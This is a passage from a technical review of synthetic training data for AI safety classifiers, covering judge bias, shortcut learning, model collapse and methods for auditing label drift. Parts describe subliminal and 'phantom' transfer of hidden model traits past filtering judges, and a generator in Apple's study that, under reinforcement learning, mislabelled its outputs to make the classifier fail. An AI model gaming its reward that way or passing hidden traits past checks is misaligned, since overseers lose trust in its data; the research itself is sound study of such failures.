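Rad and colleagues made a comparison that BARRED lacks. They trained some classifiers on data from GRAID's full pipeline and others on an equal amount of data in which a random sample of the generator's raw output replaced the accepted texts. The classifiers, ModernBERT and RoBERTa, are text encoders that are small by current standards. They sorted harmful prompts into four categories, and the table gives their F1 scores on the test sets of two public datasets.

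| Test set and classifier | Seed data only | With raw generator output | With accepted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 57 | 63 | 68 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 63 | 70 | 73 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 68 | 76 | 77 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 65 | 73 | 77 |

Classifiers trained on accepted texts did better than those trained on raw output in all four cases, by 1 to 5 points. Rad and colleagues tested the gains over the seed data for significance but don't report a test for this smaller difference. The raw sample kept the original proportion of passing and failing texts, so it contained many that would have passed. A comparison with only failing texts would probably have shown a larger difference.

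GRAID's classifiers also had some protection from the evaluator's errors. For each category, they trained on 600 seed examples with their original labels, 600 variants from the first stage and 1,200 texts from the loop, so the evaluator had screened only half of the data. BARRED's classifiers trained only on accepted examples.

Rad and colleagues also compared the style of accepted and rejected texts. On BeaverTails, accepted texts averaged 25.9 words per sentence, up from 14.5 in their seeds, while rejected texts averaged 17.9, up from 13.9. The difference between accepted and rejected texts was similar on WildGuard, where sentences averaged 34.2 and 27.9 words respectively. Accepted texts were also harder to read. On a standard readability formula, those from BeaverTails rose from a second- or third-grade level to a ninth-grade level.

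The judge may have little to do with this measurable drift in accepted data. A short prompt with one word replaced will often fail GRAID's check for similarity to the seed. Padding the prompt with irrelevant information makes it longer and less similar to the seed. Consistent with this, rejected texts shared more words with their seeds than accepted texts did. When a text fails for similarity, the generator can receive its similarity score and the maximum allowed, and this feedback favors adding still more.

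The longer sentences also don't show that the classifiers rely on length. A classifier can use length only if it differs between categories, and Rad and colleagues report averages over all categories. If the loop lengthened insults and illegal requests equally, length would not help predict the label.

If a developer put only the violating examples through a refine-until-accepted loop and took the compliant ones from real traffic, long, elaborate sentences would be a sign of a violation in the training data, even if every label was right. The developer could test whether the classifier had learned this pattern by shortening some violations and lengthening some compliant texts without changing their meaning, then checking whether the classifier's answers change.

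### Filtering and revision at equal size

BARRED's ablation can't isolate the effect of revision because it had no version that only filtered. GRAID's comparison can't either, because most of its successful texts passed in the first evaluation cycle, before any feedback. A direct test would train classifiers on equal numbers of filtered and revised examples. It would also have people label accepted examples from each revision round, to see whether later rounds contain more wrong labels or fewer hard cases. No published study appears to do either for a policy classifier.

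The nearest equivalent is the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which repairing failed question-and-answer pairs made little difference to the trained model. Each version of the data had about 3,000 training examples. With a 4-billion-parameter generator, the trained model's word overlap with the reference answers was 0.561 for filtered data and 0.560 for repaired data. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, it was 0.576 and 0.559. Using a larger generator had a bigger effect. Unfiltered data from the largest generator led to a score of 0.573, compared with 0.539 for the best filtered data from the smallest.

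An equal-size comparison leaves out the extra examples that repair saves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also think the quality differences may have been too small to show up with 3,000 examples. Their result is weak evidence that revision does little harm at this scale, and it comes from a task where the judge could check each answer against a source passage.

*Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) tested filters on instruction data that a model had already revised. Training on 4,000 examples chosen by a judge worked about as well as training on the full set, which was more than twice as large, while random selection did worse. The full set was still slightly better, so the judge probably discarded some useful examples. The experiment measured the effect of filtering after revision but did not compare revision with filtering alone.

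### How incidental features get into the data

The worry that a classifier learns the habits of whoever wrote its data predates language-model generators. In some well-known datasets for language inference, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote a second one to fit a requested label, such as "contradiction". Like BARRED's generator, they started from the label. Many wrote contradictions by adding a word like "not", so a classifier could often guess the label without comparing the two sentences. Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, cites an early paper whose title asks whether models learn "the task or the annotator".

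In model-in-the-loop data collection, people write examples until a current model gets one wrong, and other people then confirm the label. This makes it harder for artifacts that the model already exploits to enter the data, but it also ties the data to that model's weaknesses. A refine-until-accepted loop instead keeps a text when the model agrees with the label, usually without a person checking the label.

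Another response was to revise examples by hand. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how Kaushik and colleagues did this in 2020, changing documents just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on the originals failed on the revised versions, and vice versa. HaloGuard, a pair of small guardrails from Astroware AI, applies the idea to safety. For every harmful subcategory in its policy, the pipeline writes harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, such as teaching or journalism.

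BARRED changes the text and keeps the label, so its accepted data aren't designed to include such pairs, but its rejected drafts could supply them. For example, the original washing-machine chat disclosed technicians' coordinates, while the rewrite gave only service centres' coordinates, and this is exactly the difference the GPS rule is about. BARRED discards the first version. If that version were kept and labelled "violating", the pair would teach a classifier that the presence of coordinates alone doesn't decide the label. But when the judges are wrong, such a pair would teach their mistake very efficiently.

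The HaloGuard report also warns that freely generated prompts tend to be cleaner and more uniform than real ones, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it will be on real traffic. The smaller HaloGuard model averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, ahead of guardrails more than 30 times its size. That score comes from the whole training recipe, with more than a million examples, so it doesn't show how much the pairs contributed.

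Classifiers pick up such features even when better ones are available. Li, Kumar and Pathak explain that once an easy clue classifies most of the training examples correctly, the loss on those examples is small, so further training does little to teach the classifier anything else. They compared ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which model how texts with each label look and then choose the label that makes a new text most likely. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the generative approach raised the lowest accuracy on any group of comments from 53 to 61 percent. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 91 to 80 percent, which is a large drop for a guardrail.

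### Shortcuts in guardrails

A test set from the same source as the training data contains the same shortcuts, so it can't reveal them. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about detectors for fake news and sarcasm, which used text length as a clue. The paper recommends testing on a different dataset and controlling for length.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The benchmark combined 18 datasets with 105,000 samples, and the classifiers were linear models that took a language model's internal activations as input. Fomin first tested them the usual way, on held-out samples from the same datasets, then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one.

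With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the classifier had an AUC of 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on datasets it wasn't trained on. AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. For one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5 to 69.1 percent.

Part of the problem may be that each dataset has a recognisable style. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6 percent accuracy. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising their source revealed the label. Between 28 and 44 percent of the most important features depended on particular datasets. But when Fomin removed 14 of these features, the AUC barely changed, because the classifier relied on other features instead. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that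 the shortcuts cause the drop. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

BARRED's synthetic tests resemble the usual tests in this study. They use different seeds and dimensions from the training data, but the same model wrote both in the same way. A high score on them shows that the classifier can handle more text from that generator. The human tests better indicate how it would perform on text from other sources.

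BARRED's classifiers get the policy in their prompt, but this gives only limited protection against relying on incidental features. Liu, Baldini and colleagues found in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* that guardrails fine-tuned with policy definitions in their prompts still overfit the training policies and adapt poorly to new ones. A classifier is even less likely to learn to use the policy text when that text is the same in every training example, because it can fit the labels without it.

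### Subliminal learning

A person could find length and vocabulary features by reading the data, but in subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that contain no visible trace of it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model, which started from the same base model, on the rest. The student afterwards often named the owl as its favourite animal.

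If this happened in a refine-until-accepted loop, no judge could prevent it by reading the examples. The trait would come from the generator, which writes the text. It would carry over the judge's errors only if the same model was also the judge, as in BARRED and GRAID.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The rank sets how large that addition can be. They found that the effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in 13 percent without it. The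 untrained model's rate was 9 percent.

Feng and colleagues dispute the explanation. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student using rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. But training all the weights also transferred the preference when there was enough data, which for one animal meant up to a million sequences. Other ways of constraining training also strengthened the effect. BARRED trains its Qwen classifiers with LoRA at ranks 8 and 16, a method that allows subliminal learning, though it uses only 1,000 examples.

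Transfer depends more on whether the teacher and student share a base model. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that three animal preferences failed to transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

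In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed that subliminal learning can occur without a shared base, though it is usually much weaker. They trained many pairs of small models and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97 percent of runs, and the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, it happened in 19 percent of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Between two different architectures, the figures were 14 percent and 2.5 points.

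An animal preference is also very different from a rule for classifying texts. *Beyond Owls* (2026) comes a little closer, because the trait it studied was a skill, counting letters. A teacher that was good at this answered unrelated instructions, and a student with the same base model was trained on the answers. In the most successful version, the student's accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8 percent. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, no better than the 9.8 percent it scored before training.

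This evidence suggests that subliminal learning is unlikely to pass a judge's errors to the classifiers in GRAID or BARRED. GRAID uses Mixtral as both generator and judge, and its classifiers are encoders, a different type of model. BARRED's Qwen classifiers don't share a base model with GPT-5-mini. OpenAI hasn't published whether GPT-4.1-nano does, so the conclusion is less certain for that classifier. A developer who used one open model to generate and judge the data, then fine-tuned the same model as the classifier, would meet the main condition for subliminal learning.

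Traits can pass more easily between model families when the data are ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for Catholicism, answers everyday instructions. A judge given the preference removes any answer with even a subtle sign of it, but student models from other families still acquire it.

The likely reason is that the judge misses some of the signs. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found at least one in about one in 200 accepted answers. A different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of a sample of those answers and 2 percent of the others. When they generated new data and used Gemini as the filter, students named Catholicism about half as often. This is a single run, but it suggests that a policy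 classifier could learn a pattern that a careful reader would see but the judge consistently overlooks. This danger is more ordinary than hidden signals in numbers, and it could affect a student from any model family.

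## What happens when the loop feeds itself

BARRED runs once. A classifier trains on the accepted set, and nothing it learns goes back into the data. The process isn't recursive, however many revision rounds an example goes through, because the generator and judge models stay the same throughout.

The loop becomes recursive when the accepted set changes one of the models that will produce the next accepted set. A developer might fine-tune the generator on accepted examples so that more of its drafts pass. Adding accepted examples to the generator's prompt has a similar effect. BARRED starts from ten to thirty unlabelled samples per task, and replacing those with texts accepted in an earlier run would make its loop recursive. A developer might also save money by letting the trained classifier judge the next batch.

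A small error in one batch could then grow, fade, or settle at some level. Most research on this question is about generative models that train on their own output.

### Model collapse without a judge

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety when models train repeatedly on model-made data. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues brought it to wide attention. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the simplest version, in which one fits a bell curve to n real measurements, draws n new ones from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. Each sample differs a little from the curve it came from, and the next fit uses only that sample, so the average drifts and the variance shrinks towards zero. With 100 measurements per round, the variance typically falls by about 1 percent each time, so it halves in about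 70 rounds.

This assumes that each round throws away the older data. Later work, which Qiao and colleagues also summarise, kept the real data and added every synthetic batch to it. The expected variance then levels off at this fraction of the original:

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 100 that is 98 percent, so accumulating data almost eliminates the problem in this model.

In both results, the errors come from random sampling and no judge is involved, so the model loses information without drifting in any particular direction. A judge that keeps making the same mistake causes the model to drift toward that mistake.

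### Convergence to the judge

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the effect of a judge in linear regression, where they could prove the result. The real data follow

y = x·θ* + noise

where x is a list of input features, y is the outcome, and θ* is the set of true coefficients, which the model has to estimate. The first estimate comes from a limited amount of real data. In each round, the current model generates outcomes for new inputs, the judge accepts or rejects each pair of input and outcome, and a standard regression fits new coefficients to the accepted pairs alone.

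The judge has its own version of the coefficients, θc, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. It accepts a pair if

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

A pair passes only if its outcome is close to the one the judge's coefficients predict. A smaller r makes the judge stricter, and σc allows for noise. The judge's bias is ‖θ* − θc‖, the distance between the truth θ* and the judge's centre θc. The only feedback the generator gets is which pairs passed.

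After one round, the expected squared error of the new estimate has three parts. The first is random error from the synthetic sample, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second is random error left over from the initial estimate, which filtering reduces by removing outcomes far from the judge's prediction. The third is the bias the judge introduces. A round of retraining helps if the filter removes more random error than the judge adds in bias.

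Over many rounds, the bias takes over. Yi and colleagues prove that after k rounds the expected squared distance between the estimate and the judge's centre is at most

ρ^(2k) × (the same distance at the start) + sampling noise

where ρ is less than 1. The sampling noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The estimate then ends up at θc, regardless of the real data it started from. The judge's strictness affects the speed of convergence but not where the estimate ends up. If the judge is unbiased, the estimate converges to the truth, but this still takes repeated rounds. Even unlimited synthetic data can't achieve it in one.

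### A one-number example

Suppose the model has to estimate a single number whose true value is 0. The judge accepts values from −0.7 to 1.3, a range centred on 0.3. The generator's values are correctly centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

The judge cuts off more low values than high ones, so the accepted values average 0.21. The next generator is centred on 0.21, and its accepted values average 0.27. A looser judge that accepts values from −1.7 to 2.3 moves the estimate only to 0.07 in the first round, but its range is also centred on 0.3, so the estimate still ends at 0.3.

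Near the centre, each round with the strict judge leaves about 29 percent of the remaining distance, and each round with the loose judge leaves about 77 percent. If the first estimate has a typical error of s, and each round produces plenty of accepted data, the expected squared error after k rounds is roughly

(0.3 × (1 − ρ^k))² + ρ^(2k) × s²

The first term is the bias that the judge adds to the estimate, and the second is the original error, which fades. The table compares a generator that started from 4 real measurements with one that started from 100.

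| Rounds | Strict judge, 4 measurements | Loose judge, 4 measurements | Strict judge, 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The biased judge helps the generator that has 4 measurements a great deal, although the error rises again if the loop runs too long. The same judge makes the generator that has 100 measurements worse, starting in the first round. So whether to use a particular judge depends on how good the generator already is.

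Yi and colleagues also consider a judge that rejects values on one side only. Such a judge has no centre, so the estimate drifts without limit. A policy judge is arguably closer to this case, because when it checks examples labelled "violating", it rejects texts that are too mild but has no reason to reject texts that are too blatant.

Suppose severity has no upper limit, the judge flags anything above 0.3, and a generator of violations starts centred on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1. Retraining on accepted texts moves its centre to 1.1 after one round, 1.5 after two and 1.7 after three, and it keeps moving in ever smaller steps. Compliant examples would drift the other way, leaving fewer and fewer examples near the policy boundary. BARRED's request for hard cases works against this drift, but its debate checks only the label, not whether the case is hard.

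### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested their predictions on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 of these images. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, served as the judge. In each round, the judge scored the generator's new images, and the researchers retrained the generator on the top 10 percent for each digit.

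FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. After 40 rounds with a judge trained on all 60,000 real images, the best generator reached an FID of 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on those images. Without a judge, the images got much worse. Judges trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

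The generator improved so much because its judge had been trained on up to 120 times as many real digits, and the judge's selections carried some of that extra information to the generator. When the generator was first trained on all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved on the first version. In BARRED, GPT-5-mini is both generator and judge, so the judge has no such extra data and can help only if the model is better at recognising a wrong label than at avoiding one.

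A second measure, based on the probability the generator assigns to real test images, shows the later decline. Lower values are again better. In a separate run of 50 rounds, it improved for the first 10 to 15 and then worsened, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for a generator trained on all the real data. The final value was about the same whether the researchers added 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round. FID kept improving, and the digits looked sharper and cleaner. The judge rewarded realistic images but rejected too many of the kinds that were harder to generate, so checking only how the images looked would have missed the problem.

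The third experiment used XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. A language model with 135 million parameters first trained on an eighth of the dataset. In each of the 15 rounds that followed, it summarised the training articles and retrained on the best eighth of its summaries. Its scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while a version without filtering stayed near its starting score. This supports the prediction of early gains but provides little evidence about biased judges, because the filter compared each summary with the human-written one.

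### How good the judge has to be

*Escaping Model Collapse* leaves open how many mistakes a judge can make before filtering stops working. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, answer this for a single round, in a setting closer to policy classification. A model assigns labels to given inputs, a judge filters the labelled examples, and a simple classifier trains on those that pass. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong, φ the judge's acceptance rate for right labels, and ψ its acceptance rate for wrong ones. With unlimited data, the classifier learns the correct rule perfectly as long as

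p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Above this breakdown point, wrong labels outnumber right ones among the accepted examples, and the classifier learns the opposite of the correct rule.

In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 30 percent of the labels were wrong, well below the judge's breakdown point of 90 percent. In the hard category, 99 percent of the labels were wrong, which is above the stricter judge's breakdown point of about 95 percent, so the classifier would learn the rule backwards.

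This is more reassuring about random errors than about a judge's quirks, because the formula describes the judge by two overall rates. If a judge always treats symptom lists as health advice, the breakdown point for those texts is zero. A classifier flexible enough to treat them separately would learn the judge's answer, however accurate the judge is on other texts.

Feng and colleagues also found that more training data can make a classifier worse when the judge is imperfect. In one simulation with a judge that was wrong about 8 percent of the time, a classifier trained on around 10,000 accepted examples did better than one trained on more.

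They then trained a model to compute eigenvalues, numbers that summarise a matrix. Without a judge, a new model trained on 10 million of the first model's answers was less accurate than the first model. A perfect judge nearly doubled accuracy. Even with a poor judge, the new model was more accurate than the first, provided that the judge accepted all the right answers and no more than about half of the wrong ones.

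A stronger model was not always a better judge. When Llama-2 wrote news summaries, training on the ones it assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the original. Selecting with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as choosing at random. But both models selected summaries only by probability, whereas BARRED's judges read a criterion and debate it.

Strictness has drawbacks too, even when the judge is unbiased. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyzes a judge that measures the true error of each generated answer and accepts those below a threshold. A lower threshold makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. If the model's errors are large compared with the random variation in its answers, the judge also tends to accept examples that the model already handles well, which teach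 it little.

When training updates only some of the model's parameters, the error first falls and then rises as the threshold tightens. Some randomness in the generated answers can help, but too much makes the result worse. Sheen and Zhou also analysed repeated rounds in which training updates all the parameters. If the threshold is small enough relative to the randomness, the model's original error shrinks by a constant factor each round. This matches Yi and colleagues' result for an unbiased judge but relies on more realistic assumptions about the inputs.

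### What happens to variety

In the regression model of Yi and colleagues, every round adds fresh noise of the same size, so the generated data can't lose their variety. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) let the whole distribution change. Their example is an image service that offers users several pictures for each prompt and trains the next generator on the ones they pick. A user picks picture x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much people like it.

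If users choose from many pictures at once, each round multiplies the probability of picture x by e^(r(x)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A filtering loop changes the distribution in the same way, with the judge's acceptance rate a(x) in place of e^(r(x)). After t rounds, the factor is e^(t·r(x)) for user choice and a(x)^t for a judge that accepts or rejects.

Small differences in acceptance rates therefore compound, even if every label is correct. Suppose half of a generator's drafts are plain cases, which the judge accepts 99 percent of the time, and half are borderline cases, which it accepts 90 percent of the time. After one round of filtering, plain cases make up only 52 percent of the data. If each new generator reproduces its training data exactly, plain cases make up 72 percent after ten rounds and more than 99 percent after fifty.

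Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average score rises to the maximum and its variance falls to zero. The original distribution remains, restricted to the highest-scoring items. Items with equal scores keep their original proportions, so the generator loses only the variety that affects users' choices. In a policy loop, that would include variety in how close the texts are to the boundary.

The people or models making the selection may also want different things. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, suppose that a rival company pays some users to pick bad outputs. Honest users choose by the true score r, and a share φ of users choose by another score. The change in the average true score after one round then depends on two terms:

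(1 − φ) × variance of e^(true score)

φ × covariance of e^(true score) and e^(other score)

The first term is never negative. If the covariance is positive too, the average true score still rises to its maximum. If the covariance is negative, the guarantee no longer holds, and the average may oscillate or move away from the maximum. Adding real data in every round does not restore the guarantee. Losing the guarantee doesn't prove that the model will get worse, because the mathematics provides only a lower bound. But Wei and Zhang also designed attacks that worked in experiments.

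A judge that accepts some texts for the wrong reasons could have a similar effect even if no one intended it. A preference for long texts would do little harm if length were unrelated to whether the label is right. The covariance also depends on what the generator currently writes. A judge's verdicts can match the policy well overall but poorly on borderline texts, so the covariance could change from positive to negative if the generator concentrates on those texts.

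Qiao and colleagues show that selection can also undo the benefit of accumulating data. They consider a hospital or bank that checks synthetic records against its own, which cover only some of the cases that exist elsewhere. In each round, it keeps a fixed share of the generated records, those closest to a target. The average converges to that target and the variance falls to zero, even if it keeps the real data and every earlier batch. The decline follows a power law in the number of rounds, so it is fast at first and then slow.

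That result depends on ranking. As the records become more alike, the same share of them covers a narrower range, so the filter becomes stricter in absolute terms. A judge with a fixed standard, like those in BARRED, wouldn't become stricter. GRAID's threshold of 90 out of 100 is also fixed, unless a developer raises it when too many texts pass.

### From generators to policy classifiers

None of these theories describes a refine-until-accepted loop that ends in a policy classifier. In all of them, the judge only selects from finished outputs. Revision can move the data further in one round than selection can, so drift that would take many rounds of filtering could happen in one batch. The theories also don't cover the opposite possibility, that revising in response to accurate objections fixes more labels than filtering could.

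The long-run results also assume that the judge's standard stays the same. If the trained classifier becomes the next judge, the standard changes with each round and may improve. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with the policy's line at 0 and the judge's at 0.3, a classifier trained on correctly labelled, filtered drafts had its line at 0.15. If that classifier judged a new batch from the same generator, the next classifier's line would be at 0.075, and the error would halve again with each further round.

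With rewriting, however, the classifier's line was at 0.3, the same as the judge's. If this classifier became the next judge, it would pass on the same error, and so would its successors. Filtering alone gives a different result because the generator's correct labels pull the line back towards the policy. Rewriting replaces some of those labels with ones that fit the judge's line.

A classifier is also less exposed than a generator to errors from earlier rounds. It doesn't write the next batch of data unless a developer uses it for that, and developers can train it from the same pretrained model each time. Earlier errors then reach it only through the data, and each round starts with what the pretrained model learned about the meaning of the policy's words.

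### Two guardrails trained against their generators

Two recent guardrail projects trained a generator and a classifier on each other's output. Both rewarded the generator for texts that the classifier got wrong, the opposite of a loop that rewards agreement with a judge.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, from Apple, describes a classifier with 300 million parameters and a generator based on Mistral-7B. The researchers first fine-tuned the generator on examples that were hard for the classifier, excluding the hardest fifth as probable errors. They then trained the classifier on 10,000 new examples from the generator. After that, they twice used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for raising the classifier's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels.

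They tested each version on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labelled by people. AUPR in the table summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs, while F1 depends on a single one.

| Stage | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on cleaned public data | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| After fine-tuning the generator | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| After one round of reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| After two rounds | 0.47 | 0.69 |

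Fine-tuning the generator made the classifier better at ranking prompts by risk, but worse at classifying them at the cut-off in use. The first round of reinforcement learning brought no further improvement, and after the second, both scores were the worst in the table.

When the researchers read the generated texts, they found that the generator had begun writing unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones, because mislabelling the text was the easiest way to make the classifier wrong. One prompt labelled "safe" asked for a way to manipulate people into believing that something was happening. Other reinforcement-learning methods made the generator break down entirely when the rewards were too uniform, and the paper's examples of broken output include long strings of the word "and".

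The second project went better. In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail for Chinese text that covers 31 categories of harm. They first trained a classifier on about 405,000 examples. Then they had an unmodified generator rewrite each example four times, and they trained a new classifier on the originals and the rewrites.

In the next round, that classifier labelled the rewrites, and the generator rated their quality from 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues then updated the generator for the only time, training it to prefer rewrites that the classifier had got wrong, with priority for those rated at least 3. The updated generator produced a new batch, and they trained the final classifier from scratch on the original data and that batch.

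The table shows F1 on the project's own test set. The researchers tried two methods for training the generator, direct preference optimisation (a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse outputs) and their own variant of it.

| Classifier size | Original data | Unmodified generator | Trained generator, standard method | Trained generator, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 63.8 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 82.7 |
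| 4B | 79.9 | 85.5 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| 8B | 78.9 | 84.4 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

Only the last two columns involve feedback from the classifier. Training the generator with the new method raised classifier scores by 4 to 5 points compared with the unmodified generator. With the standard method, the smallest classifier lost almost 5 points, so the same feedback can help or hurt depending on how the generator learns from it.

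These scores don't show whether the classifiers follow the policy more closely. Four language models voted to calibrate the labels in both the training and test data, with a fifth breaking ties. Part of the improvement could be closer agreement with that panel, including its mistakes.

Tests from other sources are more independent, but Yu and colleagues report those results only for the final classifiers, so the results can't show what the second round contributed. On ChineseSafe, an outside set of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter classifier scored 77.4, and the strict version of Qwen3Guard, a rival guardrail of the same size, scored 59.8. On BeaverTails, which has human labels, the two were nearly equal, at 79.7 and 79.1. The lead may be smaller there because BeaverTails tests chatbot responses, while most of CHILLGuard's data are prompts.

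Neither project ran enough rounds to test the long-run predictions. Apple's generator went through one round of fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning, and CHILLGuard's went through a single update, while Yi and colleagues ran 15 to 60 rounds in their experiments. But Apple's results show that a loop can go wrong within two rounds when nothing checks the labels.

A judge placed between the generator and the classifier could catch swapped labels like Apple's. But the generator would then be rewarded for finding texts where the judge accepts the label and the classifier doesn't. At first, the classifier would probably be wrong about most of these texts, and training on them would help. As the classifier improved, a larger share of the remaining disagreements would be the judge's errors, and further training would teach those errors to the classifier.

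## How to detect and limit drift toward the judge

Every accepted label agrees with the judge, so a developer needs labels from people to detect drift.

### Auditing the accepted set

The most direct check is to have people label random accepted examples from each revision round. They should see the policy and the text, but not the target label, the judge's verdict or the revision history, since any of these could influence them. Mixing in some rejected drafts keeps the annotators from assuming that every text has passed, and their labels show how often the judge rejects good examples.

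If people find errors in a share p of n examples, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 10 percent of 300 examples have errors, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, so the true error rate probably lies between 6.6 and 13.4 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

One random sample of 300 would contain very little from the later rounds. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 drafts and three rounds of revision.

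| Round in which the example passed | Accepted | Wrong labels | Share wrong | Expected in a random sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 660 | 30 | 5% | 210 |
| Round 1 | 178 | 27 | 15% | 57 |
| Round 2 | 65 | 16 | 25% | 21 |
| Round 3 | 39 | 10 | 25% | 12 |

If 3 of the 12 examples from round 3 are wrong, the true error rate could be between about 9 and 53 percent. For the same amount of work, people could label all 104 examples from the last two rounds and about 100 from each of the other groups. The overall error rate is then the average of the four groups' error rates, weighted by the number of accepted examples in each group.

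Two people should label each text independently. If both disagree with the existing label, it is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, the developer should count the text separately as contested, because a vague policy may be the cause.

After labelling a text, the annotators can also read what the generator had to include and check whether it is still there. They label first because the generator's instructions could give away the target label. This check would catch rewrites like the conjunctivitis answer, which kept a correct label but lost the symptoms that made it hard.

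The sample has to be random, as a review in *HaloGuard 1.0* illustrates. The review covered 1,420 cases in which the guardrail disagreed with the labels of public benchmarks. Under HaloGuard's own policy, the benchmark label was wrong in 731 of them. One benchmark had labelled "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, for example. Correcting these labels raised the smaller model's F1 score from 90.9 to 95.3. Reviewing only disagreements couldn't lower the score, because it misses the texts that the guardrail and the benchmark both got wrong, even though *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected figures conservative.

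### Testing where people and the judge disagree

An audit measures drift in the data. To find out whether the classifier has inherited it, a developer needs a test set that the judge never touched, made of real texts with human labels. The next step is to run the judge on those texts, set up exactly as it was in the loop, and pick out the ones where it disagrees with people. Since there are only two labels, the classifier must agree with one side or the other on each of these texts:

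share siding with the judge = (disputed texts where the classifier agrees with the judge) ÷ (all disputed texts)

A classifier can agree with the judge on a high share of the disputed texts without having learned the judge's errors, because models often make the same mistakes independently. The developer should compare this share with that of a second classifier, which starts from the same model and trains on the same number of examples, but ones the judge didn't screen. If the second classifier agrees with the judge on 30 percent of the disputed texts and the loop's classifier agrees on 60 percent, the loop has probably passed on the judge's errors. If both agree on 60 percent, the errors probably have another source.

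BARRED's published results show only that, on health advice, the trained classifier sided with GPT-5-mini on at most 22 of about 54 disputed texts, or 41 percent. With so few texts, the margin of error is about 13 points. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time produces only 100 disputed texts per 1,000 labelled ones, so a precise test needs several thousand human labels. Choosing texts close to the boundary would produce more disputes, but the sample would no longer represent ordinary traffic.

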